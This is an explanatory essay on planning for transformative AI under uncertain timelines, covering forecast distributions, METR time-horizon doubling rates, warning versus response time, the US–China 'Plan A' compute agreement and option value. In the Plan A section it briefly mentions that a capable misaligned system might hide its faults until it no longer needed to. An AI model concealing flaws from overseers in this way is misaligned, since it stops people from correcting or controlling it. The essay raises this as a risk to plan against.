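# Planning for transformative AI under uncertain timelines: reversible measures, early-warning indicators and the speed of budgets

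## Why the date is uncertain and what a doubling time means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the worldwide rate of technological progress. Nobody knows when it will arrive, but governments and other public institutions still have to decide how to respond. Many responses, such as staffing a testing laboratory, retraining a workforce or passing a law, take years, while some measures of AI capability double within months. Planning for transformative AI is largely the problem of making these slow responses keep pace with AI progress without knowing the date.

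### How far apart the credible dates lie

In this field, a timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which transformative AI arrives, rather than a single date. It might include, for example, a 10% chance of arrival by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2038. Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, argues for stating the whole distribution. Ord's own has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years, so he sees a 10% chance of arrival within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. He uses a demanding definition of transformative AI, which requires that it could take over the world if it had the wrong aims and that it is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

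Distributions like this rise quickly to an early peak and then trail off for decades, so a single year describes them badly. Ord's best example is the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for the arrival of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. By American presidential term, the probabilities were 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for later. A planner who prepared only for the most likely term would have ignored almost two thirds of the probability.

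The AI Futures Project also forecasts milestones inside AI companies. One is the "Automated Coder", the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). In August the project moved its dates slightly closer again and said it was assuming that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it.

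The large move in forecasts came in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. The evidence that moved them most was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that models from Anthropic, which develops Claude, had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own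 development?* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, read the same material and still puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

Other forecasts are decades later. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its standing panel of experts and people with strong forecasting records. The panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, conditional on arrival before 2100. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, a Korean comparison of forecasts, explains that the panel's definition is demanding, because the AI has to outdo professionals in the top tenth across non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's *State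 of AI Report*, which predicts AGI in 2027 without defining it, so nobody will be able to score the prediction.

Over five years, the average expected wait for AGI on Metaculus, a community forecasting website, fell from about 50 years to about 5, according to a chart that Ord reproduces. Metaculus settles its questions on "weak" and "strong" AGI by listed capability tests. A system could pass these tests without changing civilisation, so a Metaculus date and Ord's 2038 are estimates of different events.

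Differences in definition seem to account for much of the spread in forecast dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers in which the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. The median for "full automation of labour", which sounds much the same, was 2116, 69 years later. Even with the definition held fixed, changing how the question is framed can move answers by ten to fifteen years.

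Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still often reach very different conclusions. They trace the disagreement to three questions: whether current approaches can reach general intelligence at all, how fast new capabilities spread through society, and how fast capabilities grow once AI systems do the work of developing better AI systems (AI research automation). METR's November report bears on the third question, so it is strong evidence for someone who already expected automated research to be decisive, but much weaker evidence for someone whose doubts are about how AI will spread through hospitals and ministries.

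Forecasts have moved in both directions. A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of remote jobs was 2027; he then lengthened his timelines, and shortened them again this year. Recent errors have mostly been underestimates of progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions and found that superforecasters (people with the best records in geopolitical forecasting) and the general public had underestimated progress most, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. One of those leaders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, thought in December 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away, but by October 2026 he said 2028 or 2029 (Tom's Guide, *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, 2026). Eighteen months is a short record, and it is weak evidence about events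 that have not happened yet. Ord expects the uncertainty to last until the events arrive, so he wants institutions to plan for the whole range of dates.

### The time horizon and its growth

An indicator is a quantity that people track to judge how AI is progressing. A leading indicator moves before the change of interest, a coincident indicator moves with it, and a lagging indicator moves after it. For mass unemployment, the share of office tasks that AI can do is a leading indicator, and the unemployment rate is a coincident one.

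Most talk of "doubling" refers to the time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed people with the relevant expertise on a set of tasks, mostly in software. They then ran AI models on the same tasks and, for each model, fitted a curve of the success rate against the human time. The task length at which that curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. Some planners prefer the 80% horizon, which is much shorter. Both horizons are measured in human working time, so a model with a five-hour 50% horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person five hours, though it may finish them in minutes.

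The doubling time, *d*, is how long the horizon takes to double. If *d* is constant, a horizon of *H* today becomes *H* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after time *t*. With *d* in months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(12/*d*) each year.

Published values of *d* differ by more than a factor of two. METR's original data gave a doubling about every 7 months over 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) rebuilt its test suite with more long tasks and got a doubling time of 131 days on data since 2023 and 89 days on data since 2024. Later estimates were nearer four months, the figure in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's newest results. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites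 The Information for a doubling time of 3.6 months and reports that the best models now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The last two columns below are calculated from each doubling time. The final column shows how long the horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working year (2,000 hours), which is about 5.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth per year | From week-long to year-long tasks |
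|---|---|---|---|
| About 7 months | METR, 2019 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 40 months |
| 131 days | METR, data since 2023 | 6.9 times | 24 months |
| About 4 months | Newsroom America | 8 times | 23 months |
| 3.6 months | Faisal, on METR's November update | 10 times | 20 months |
| 89 days | METR, data since 2024 | 17 times | 17 months |

Small differences in *d* compound, so over two years the slowest rate in the table multiplies the horizon by 11 and the fastest by nearly 300. Much of the gap comes from the choice of starting year, because the trend has steepened. A fit that starts in 2019 includes the earlier, slower years, while one that starts in 2024 uses fewer models and is therefore noisier. A planner who expects the recent speed-up to last should use the later data, and one who thinks it is temporary should use the longer record.

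The individual data points are uncertain too. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the best horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours. By early March, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at roughly 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval covers more than three and a half doublings, which is over a year of progress if each doubling takes four months.

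### What a doubling time leaves out

"Doubles every four months" describes the length of tasks on one kind of test, not AI in general. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units as degrees Celsius do, so nobody can say that a doubled score means doubled ability. Going from one hour to two may be harder or easier than going from one month to two. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project had the same difficulty when they could not settle which time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite value would. This is one reason they now give more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

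Economic effect is a separate matter. METR's own summary of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) cautioned that the link between rising capabilities and real-world impact is unclear. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from inside two companies to argue that the gap is very large. He finds that AI reaches 80% success on real work only for tasks of around nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI (the second figure includes his own adjustment), while horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer. The real-work times are short partly because of the 80% standard. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 46% success on research tasks of two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March, so at a 50% standard OpenAI's figure would be in hours rather than minutes. Still, a business that cannot check every output needs the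 higher standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual work at the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for an employee.

Doubled task length also does not mean doubled danger, which depends on who can use a system, what they want and how good the defences are. If attackers and defenders both get better tools, several doublings may change little, and then one more may let amateurs do what only specialists could do before. Sarma and colleagues therefore want safety measures to depend on whether a new capability changes an existing risk, for example by shifting the balance between attack and defence in computer security.

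The same goes for public money. The cost of a testing institute depends on how many systems it examines and what its staff earn, and the cost of supporting displaced workers depends on how many there are. A ministry that tied its AI budget to a four-month doubling time would spend eight times as much after a year, although a longer time horizon doesn't by itself justify the increase. The doubling time is more useful as a measure of how quickly knowledge goes out of date. If the horizon doubles every four months, a year-old assessment describes systems with an eighth of today's horizon.

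### Warning time and response time

Warning time is the time between a recognised signal and the event it warns of. If a testing institute notices in January that AI systems will soon be able to run a cyberattack unaided, and criminals get such systems in October, the warning time is nine months. Response time is the time between a decision to act and when the measure starts working. If a testing centre opens two years after a minister approves it, the response time is two years.

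A measure that waits for a signal helps only if the warning time exceeds the response time, and any delay in deciding shortens the warning time. The doubling time determines how early the signal has to be. Suppose a government wants its testing centre ready when AI can do year-long projects, and needs two years to build it. With a 7-month doubling time, it has to start when the time horizon reaches about 186 hours. With a 4-month doubling time it has to start at 31 hours, and with 89 days at about 7 hours. Frontier models are now at roughly 40 hours, so on the two faster estimates the government should already have started. The calculation assumes a steady trend, and year-long tasks are only a stand-in for transformative AI, but it shows that the start date depends heavily on the doubling time, which METR itself has put at both 7 months and 89 days.

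Institutions can also act before any signal, but they may pay for something they turn out not to need. That risk is smaller if a measure is reversible, meaning that the institution can end it later, recover most of its cost and leave few lasting effects. Renting computing power for a public laboratory by the month is reversible, unlike building a data centre. Reversible measures have option value, the value of keeping a choice open until people know more. A robust measure is worth its cost whether transformative AI comes early or late. Better security for hospital networks is probably one such measure.

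Four views of how to plan follow from different judgements about warning and response:

- Plan around the earliest credible date, because institutions that prepare too late may get no second chance.
- Start now with measures that can be undone, because they buy protection early and cost little if transformative AI comes late.
- Agree triggers in advance, meaning indicator values at which a stated action or review begins, because institutions that start arguing only when the signal comes will use up their warning time.
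- Wait for observable effects, because forecasts have been unreliable and money spent on the wrong problem is hard to get back.

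## The case for planning around the earliest credible date

People who want institutions to plan around the earliest credible date mostly accept that transformative AI will probably arrive later. They argue that preparing too late is a worse mistake than preparing too early. If a government prepares for 2029 and nothing happens until 2050, it has spent some money too soon, but it may have no working safeguards if it prepares for 2050 and transformative AI arrives in 2029.

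### Weighing the two mistakes

Written as an inequality, the rule is to act if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that transformative AI arrives early, *L* is the loss that acting now would avoid if it does, and *C* is the cost of acting.

Suppose a government is considering a £500 million programme to test AI systems and secure critical networks. It takes *p* as 10%, Ord's probability for roughly the next three years. It guesses that early arrival would do £100 billion of damage to an unprepared country and that the programme would prevent a tenth of that, so *L* is £10 billion. Then *p* × *L* is £1 billion, twice the programme's cost. The government should go ahead at any probability above 5%, so an official can think early arrival very unlikely and still support the programme.

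The break-even probability falls further if the programme is useful even when AI comes late. Sarma and colleagues, who set out the arguments on both sides, point out that testing facilities, technical staff and monitoring capacity would strengthen a country whichever timeline proved right. If the programme were still worth £300 million with a late arrival, the break-even probability would drop from 5% to about 2%.

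*L* is the least well-supported number here, because nobody has measured how much damage a testing programme would prevent. If it were 4% rather than 10%, the same programme would fail the test. Much of the apparent disagreement about dates is actually disagreement about whether anything a government could do now would help.

### Why waiting may not settle the question

The inequality compares acting now with not acting at all, but a government can also wait until it knows more. Waiting is attractive only if the uncertainty shrinks while there is still time to respond. Like Ord, Sarma and colleagues doubt that it will. They compare AI with military contingencies such as a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

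The decisive acceleration may also happen inside AI companies, where outsiders would see little of it. Sarma and colleagues consider the share of AI research done by AI systems to be the leading indicator most directly relevant to sudden gains in capability. The companies are best placed to measure this share, but competition and fear of regulation give them reasons to keep it private. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic is only a partial exception.

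In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give a reason why an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that capabilities rise very rapidly, could look small until shortly before it became overwhelming. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while AI research effort grows more than 30-fold. They get the AI figure by multiplying three yearly trends. Computing power for the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given performance by a factor of three, and improvements made after the main training run are worth perhaps another factor of three. The last factor is an informal estimate by Anthropic.

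The same pattern appears at a much slower rate. Suppose AI systems do 1% as much research as humans, and their contribution grows tenfold each year while the human contribution stays flat. Total research effort rises by 9% in the first year, which is easy to miss, then by 82% in the second and 450% in the third. A government that waited for a clear jump in the total would have about a year's warning before the explosive phase. The example assumes that AI can substitute for humans in every part of research. If some steps still need people or slow experiments, the rise will be more gradual.

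The world would also be least prepared if transformative AI arrived early, with few specialists, untested laws and hardly any international institutions to govern it. An extra person or an extra million pounds may therefore achieve more in an early scenario than in a late one, when many others will be working on the problem. Ord accepts this, and wants governments to put more weight on early arrival than its probability alone would justify. But he worries that people who already work on AI risk have gone beyond hedging and are betting on an early date.

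One commenter on Ord's essay accepted most of his points but still concluded that most people should focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at them should do little harm if AI comes late. Another reader disputed the claim about harm, arguing that AI companies including Anthropic say powerful AI is coming soon anyway and that responsible developers had better be at the frontier, and then push the frontier forward. Sarma and colleagues argue more generally that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may speed up the development they predict. Their example is Moore's Law, an observation about chips that became a target the whole industry worked to meet. Early dates do carry this risk, but it comes mainly from investing in faster AI, and a ministry that hires model testers does very little to speed up AI development.

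### What later AI systems could not fix

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue against postponing all preparation except alignment, which means making sure that AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. The argument for postponing the rest is that AI systems may soon be far more capable than people, and well-aligned ones could then sort out everything else. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into a decade or less, and to bring what they call grand challenges: new weapons, seizures of power by whoever controls the best systems, the legal status of digital minds, and claims to resources in space. They give several reasons why AI won't be able to handle all of these for us.

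Some of the challenges arrive too early for AI to help with them. For example, a system that can help design a biological weapon might exist well before one that anyone would trust to run the defence against it.

Some options are also available only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that agreements to share power after advanced AI arrives are feasible only if they are made before it arrives. As long as nobody knows who will be ahead, every party has a reason to sign as insurance against losing, but once one company or country has a commanding lead, it has much less reason to do so. They make a similar case for spreading data centres and chip production across several democratic countries now.

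Another reason to plan around the earliest credible date is that the first laws on digital minds or on property in space will probably shape later ones, because courts and negotiators tend to start from what already exists. A better adviser who arrived ten years later would have to undo a settlement that already had owners and defenders.

Another reason to plan for an early date is that faster research doesn't speed up parliaments, courts or public consultations to the same degree. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, possibly because such meetings require at least 15 days' public notice. To illustrate the mismatch, they imagine the technology of the past century arriving in ten years. On that schedule, the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President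 Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

These reasons are strongest for slow work that nobody can speed up later, such as reforming an emergency procedure or negotiating a treaty. They give less guidance on when to begin, which still depends on the date. But the paper does rule out waiting for capable AI to arrive before starting to prepare.

### Plan A

In July 2026, Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues turned this view into a full programme, Plan A, in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. They present it as a year-by-year scenario that they recommend rather than predict. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) would arrive in 2030 without government action, but under Plan A the United States and China delay it until 2040.

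Kokotajlo explained the four principles behind the plan on a podcast, 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*:

- **Buy time.** Governments prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so that capabilities grow at something nearer their historical pace.
- **Make research transparent.** Companies publish how they train their models and what happens in their research data centres, while customers' conversations stay private.
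- **Spread AI widely.** Several companies in several countries reach similar levels, so nobody gets a monopoly.
- **Keep progress reversible.** If the agreement fails, the parties destroy the data centres built under it, so that a renewed race starts from roughly the old level of computing power.

In the last principle, "reversible" has the unusual sense that the parties could restore the earlier balance of power, but would lose the data centres and not recover their costs. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's machines. They might instead build in third countries, with American data centres in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that either side could destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

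The agreement has to work between two governments that expect each other to cheat. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, sets out the steps in *Introducing Plan A*. First, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is practical because only a handful of firms can design or make them. They then trace existing chips through sales records and the huge power demand of large data centres, which by the scenario's estimate would find 98.5% of them. Finally, they move the chips into licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect, though each country still regulates its own companies.

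On this account, China would have two reasons to agree. Its leaders share many of the worries about disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie is better for them than losing to the United States. The remaining 1.5% of chips could go into a secret project, but Alexander reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. Plan A aims to finish within about a decade partly for this reason, and partly because arms control agreements tend to break down. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026.

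In the scenario, AI development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two countries install monitoring equipment. It resumes cautiously and stops again in the 2030s, when AI systems outperform top human experts. Large numbers of those systems then work on alignment, and the pause lasts until the problem is solved. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few months would almost certainly be too short for this, because a capable, misaligned system might hide its faults until it no longer needed to.

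The monitoring would be cheap. Kokotajlo estimates that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and that monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. The larger sacrifice would be the progress that the two countries would forgo, including medicines and other benefits that faster AI might have brought. Proponents of Plan A reply that life under it would hardly feel slow. In their scenario, governments cap economic growth at one doubling a year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, while the rest live on a citizens' dividend. Those numbers come from the project's own modelling, and someone who expects AI to spread slowly has little reason to accept them.

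It makes sense to apply the inequality to each part of the programme separately. Building the monitoring equipment has a small *C* and keeps a deal possible, so even a modest probability of early arrival could justify it. A pause of several years has an enormous *C* and needs a much higher *p* or a very large *L*. Kokotajlo's list of steps for the United States to take now includes some with a small *C*, such as tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and hiring AI experts into government. It also includes limiting the computing power that companies may use for research, perhaps to 20% of their total, which would have a far larger *C* if the danger turned out to be distant.

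Critics dispute both the plan's premise and its political feasibility. According to Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the loudest objection was that superintelligence is not coming soon, so there is no reason to make large sacrifices to slow it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, grants that both governments could fear uncontrolled AI, but denies that a shared fear amounts to a bargain each side would have an incentive to keep. In support, he cites the plan's own authors, who individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening and whose analysis gives about a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. The range on 80,000 Hours is slightly higher, at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo adds a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments adopt the plan.

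The AI Futures Project's estimate that a secret project would have less than a 10% chance of victory is also less certain than it looks. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the team remains substantially uncertain. A reader of the organisation's blog quoted the estimate, then objected that China might sign the deal and cheat anyway, since the deal would slow America down whatever happened to the hidden chips. Another reader, discussing the organisation's scenario, thought that controls on data centres would fail if somebody published a much more efficient learning algorithm, and wanted restrictions on sharing research. The organisation replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

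Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He expects this to slow China too, because Chinese developers build largely on American progress. Domestic regulation is easier to begin than a treaty, but it gives up the guarantee that made the treaty acceptable to people who fear losing the race.

Some proposals are stricter than Plan A, and others are more modest. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would delay superintelligence, potentially for decades. Kokotajlo would lean towards something that strict if he believed deals could stay stable for that long. Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026) favours "AI safety in parallel", which he calls modest and pragmatic. A planner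 who believes in early dates could still choose Sheehan's approach, reasoning that a small agreement in 2027 would protect more people than a large one that is never reached.

### What over-preparing costs

Sarma and colleagues warn that the inequality is easy to abuse because *C* is hard to see. A disaster after too little preparation would be vivid, and voters would know whom to blame, but the losses from too much preparation are spread across many people and years. Money spent on speculative scenarios can't be spent on present problems, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because a rule discouraged them.

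In the earlier example, *C* was £500 million, the programme's price. But if the same money would produce £1.2 billion of benefits in hospitals, the true cost of the programme is £1.2 billion, which exceeds its expected benefit of £1 billion. Supporters of early planning therefore have to show that their programme beats the best alternative use of the money, not just that the stakes are high.

Regulation carries risks too. Large developers can afford compliance departments and start-ups often can't, so a hurried safety law may protect the leading companies from competition. Restrictions on openly available models can also concentrate power in a few laboratories, and badly drafted rules can block defensive uses of AI. People who plan for early dates also fear concentrated power, so these effects would worsen some of the dangers they are planning for. Plan A tries to avoid this by requiring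 companies to publish their research and letting rivals catch up. The objection applies in full to a licensing regime without those provisions.

The most general complaint is that the argument doesn't limit what it can justify. If the possible loss is £100 trillion, a £500 million programme passes the test as long as it has a five-in-a-million chance of preventing that loss. Supporters of almost any proposal could claim such a chance, including those on opposite sides, such as people who want to slow domestic AI down and people who want to speed it up to stay ahead of China.

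One reply is to apply the test to each additional pound. The first testing laboratory may prevent a great deal of harm and the tenth very little, so *L* falls as spending rises. Another is to require evidence that a measure would work, so that a huge potential loss cannot make up for an invented probability. With those limits, the asymmetry can justify a substantial programme, but not an unlimited one. Sarma and colleagues take a similar position on security. They want policies against dangerous capabilities to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, because building a testing capacity too early does much less harm than lacking one when it is needed. They don't extend that rule to the labour market, where they think governments can mostly respond to effects they observe, provided they have built the support systems beforehand.

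### When the named year passes quietly

Plans made for an early date will usually turn out to be too early. If an institution prepares for transformative AI by 2029 because it has a 10% chance of arriving by then, there is a 90% chance that 2029 will pass without it, even if the forecast was perfect. The officials who understood this may have moved on by then, and their successors will remember the forecast only as a prediction that AI would arrive by 2029.

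Ord expects *AI 2027* to suffer in this way. *AI 2027* used the year as an illustrative early scenario, and Kokotajlo's median was already later when it was being written, but many newspapers reported 2027 as a prediction. Ord fears that people who warn about AI could be discredited by 2035, just when their advice might be needed. People do remember failed predictions. In one response to Plan A that Zvi records, someone asked why nobody had learned from the radiologists, whose jobs AI was once supposed to take within a few years.

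The best protection against a missed date is to state its probability alongside it and fund the work on that basis. Defence ministries don't lose their budgets when a war they planned for doesn't happen, because nobody understood the plan as a forecast. Forecasters can also revise their dates in public. In 2025, Kokotajlo and others moved theirs later, which Sarma and colleagues took as a healthy sign that the forecasters were responding to evidence.

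That defence is weaker for the forecasts of November 2026. The AI Futures Project now treats 2027 as a central estimate for its Superhuman AI Researcher rather than an early scenario. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows development, which makes it harder to score. If governments or companies do slow development and no such system appears in 2027, supporters will credit the warning, while critics will call it false.

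## The case for starting with measures that can be undone

People who favour starting with reversible measures want governments to act before anyone knows when transformative AI will arrive, while keeping the cost of a mistake low. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, the cost to the public will depend on what governments bought in preparation. A ministry can let a one-year contract lapse, but it can't return a power line. The case for reversible measures combines Ord's argument for planning across the whole range of possible dates with option value, an older idea from economics.

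### Planning for every credible date

In his Forethought essay, Ord warns against two mistakes that he thinks are common in policy. One is to believe the most convenient date for transformative AI because experts disagree. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, and carries on as if it won't because the experts also consider that outcome credible. The other mistake is to wait for the experts to agree. By the time they do, a minister may have only blunt measures left.

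Ord instead proposes a portfolio in which society as a whole does some work that will be useful if transformative AI comes early and some that will be useful if it comes late, so no single project has to suit every timeline.

The late case needs separate thought because the world will have changed. By 2035 the United States will have had at least one change of president, and a financial crash may have put today's leading AI companies out of business. China may have built its own advanced chip industry or invaded Taiwan. Ord therefore argues for being less enthusiastic about plans that depend on present circumstances. He argues for breadth rather than reversibility itself, but the two are connected because an institution that can end a measure can also replace it when the companies or technology it was designed for disappear.

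Slow projects can still be worthwhile. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives before then. The risk of being too late therefore removes only a fifth of the book's expected value. The same calculation applies to a five-year programme to train AI evaluators, but for someone whose median forecast for transformative AI is 2030, the programme would lose more than half its expected value.

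Sarma and colleagues sort measures by how much their value depends on when powerful AI arrives. Their robust measures, which are useful whenever it arrives, include testing, staff, monitoring and forums for international coordination. These are general capacities, so they would stay useful even if researchers switched to a different kind of AI. Other measures make sense only on one timeline. Strict safety requirements in the near term make sense if powerful AI is close, and a wait-and-see policy on retraining workers makes sense if it isn't. Sarma and colleagues want decision-makers to state openly which timeline they are assuming and plan to revisit that assumption.

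The easiest measures to justify are both reversible and robust, meaning worth taking on any timeline. Some measures have only one of these properties. Sarma and colleagues consider research programmes and computing infrastructure worth supporting on any timeline, but these take years to build, and governments waste money by starting and stopping them. A government could lift a halt to AI training in a day, but would want one only if danger were near.

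### Where option value comes from

The idea of option value began in the study of land use. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered an irreversible development with uncertain future benefits. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

Suppose a valley will be worth 60 in the next decade if a company dams it. If the company leaves it wild, it will be worth either 10 or 90, with equal probability, and nobody will know which until the decade begins. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so a planner who compares averages builds the dam now. A planner who waits can build the dam if the wild valley turns out to be worth 10, and keep the valley wild if it turns out to be worth 90. The average result is then 75, which is 15 better than building now. That 15 is the option value, before subtracting whatever the delay costs.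 In general,

option value = E[max(*D*, *W*)] − max(E[*D*], E[*W*])

where *D* is the later value of the dammed valley, *W* is the later value of the wild one, and E means the expected value. The result is never negative, because someone who chooses after the news can't do worse on average than someone who chooses before it.

Dixit and Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied similar reasoning to companies. A firm that builds a factory at once can't get its money back if the price of its product falls. If it waits, it gives up some early profit but can choose to build only if the price rises. This makes the opportunity to invest like a call option, which gives its holder the right, but no obligation, to buy a share at a fixed price. Fisher's *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997) showed that the land and factory versions are mathematically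 equivalent. In both, waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something in the meantime and can still change course.

Irreversibility can count against waiting as well as against acting, so a preference for measures that can be undone isn't an argument for doing nothing about AI. *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) explains this for climate policy. A power company that installs pollution filters can't recover the cost, which is a reason to wait for better evidence. But greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for many years and some ecosystems may never recover, which is a reason to act now. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both effects, so it can make a policy look better or worse than it is.

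Sunk costs, meaning costs that nobody can recover, may have a large effect. In Pindyck's first model, the whole cost of the policy is sunk and the damage done by each unit of pollution fluctuates unpredictably. The government should wait until that damage reaches γ/(γ − 1) times the level at which an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve the policy, where γ depends on the discount rate and on the trend and volatility of the damage. With a 4% discount rate and no trend, the damage has to reach twice the ordinary level if annual volatility is 20% (γ = 2), and 3.7 times that level if volatility is 40%. These multiples don't apply to AI, where the loss might come in one jump rather than through gradual fluctuations.

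The economist Charles Sims notes that the incentive to wait is often stronger than the incentive to act early against irreversible environmental damage. Sunk costs and political inflexibility are among the reasons for waiting. For AI, the incentive to act early could be stronger, because some possible losses, such as a permanent seizure of power, are far worse than a wasted budget.

In earlier work that Pindyck reviews, Charles Kolstad modelled a pollutant that never disperses. If the policy had no sunk cost, the prospect of learning more was a reason to pollute less now, but if the cost was partly sunk, uncertainty could favour polluting either more or less. In another model, he found that temporary emissions cuts were better than permanent ones. For AI, this means that the more of a measure's cost a government can recover, the weaker the case for waiting, while the case for preventing irreversible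 harm does not change.

### A worked example

Suppose a measure costs 15 and averts a loss of 50 if transformative AI arrives early. If the government can't recover any of the cost, the earlier rule *p* × *L* > *C* becomes *p* × 50 > 15, so the probability of early arrival has to exceed 30% to justify the measure.

Now suppose the government gets 12 back once it can rule out early arrival. The measure still costs 15 in the early case, but only 3 in the late one. It pays when

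*p* × 50 > 15 − (1 − *p*) × 12

which simplifies to 38*p* > 3, or *p* above about 8%. More generally, if *R* is the amount recovered, the break-even probability is (*C* − *R*)/(*L* − *R*).

Many of the credible forecasts lie between those two thresholds. Ord gives a 10% chance of arrival within about three years, and Kokotajlo's earlier forecast was 28% for the current presidential term. At either probability, the government should buy the reversible measure and reject an otherwise identical one whose cost it can't recover.

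The calculation assumes that the news comes while the government can still recover the 12. If only half of that is recoverable when the news arrives, the break-even probability rises to about 20%, and if none of it is, the probability returns to 30%. A government may still be able to recover money if the uncertainty lasts, as Ord thinks it will, because it doesn't need to learn when transformative AI will arrive. If it bought the measure to cover the years before 2030, it will know by the end of 2029 whether that period has passed safely, so it needs a contract or an asset that still has some value then.

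A government sometimes learns more by acting than by waiting. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher's result depends on "independent learning", in which information comes with time whatever the decision-maker does. Some information about AI comes this way, such as a company's published test results. But a government without its own testers may never find out what a confidential model can do.

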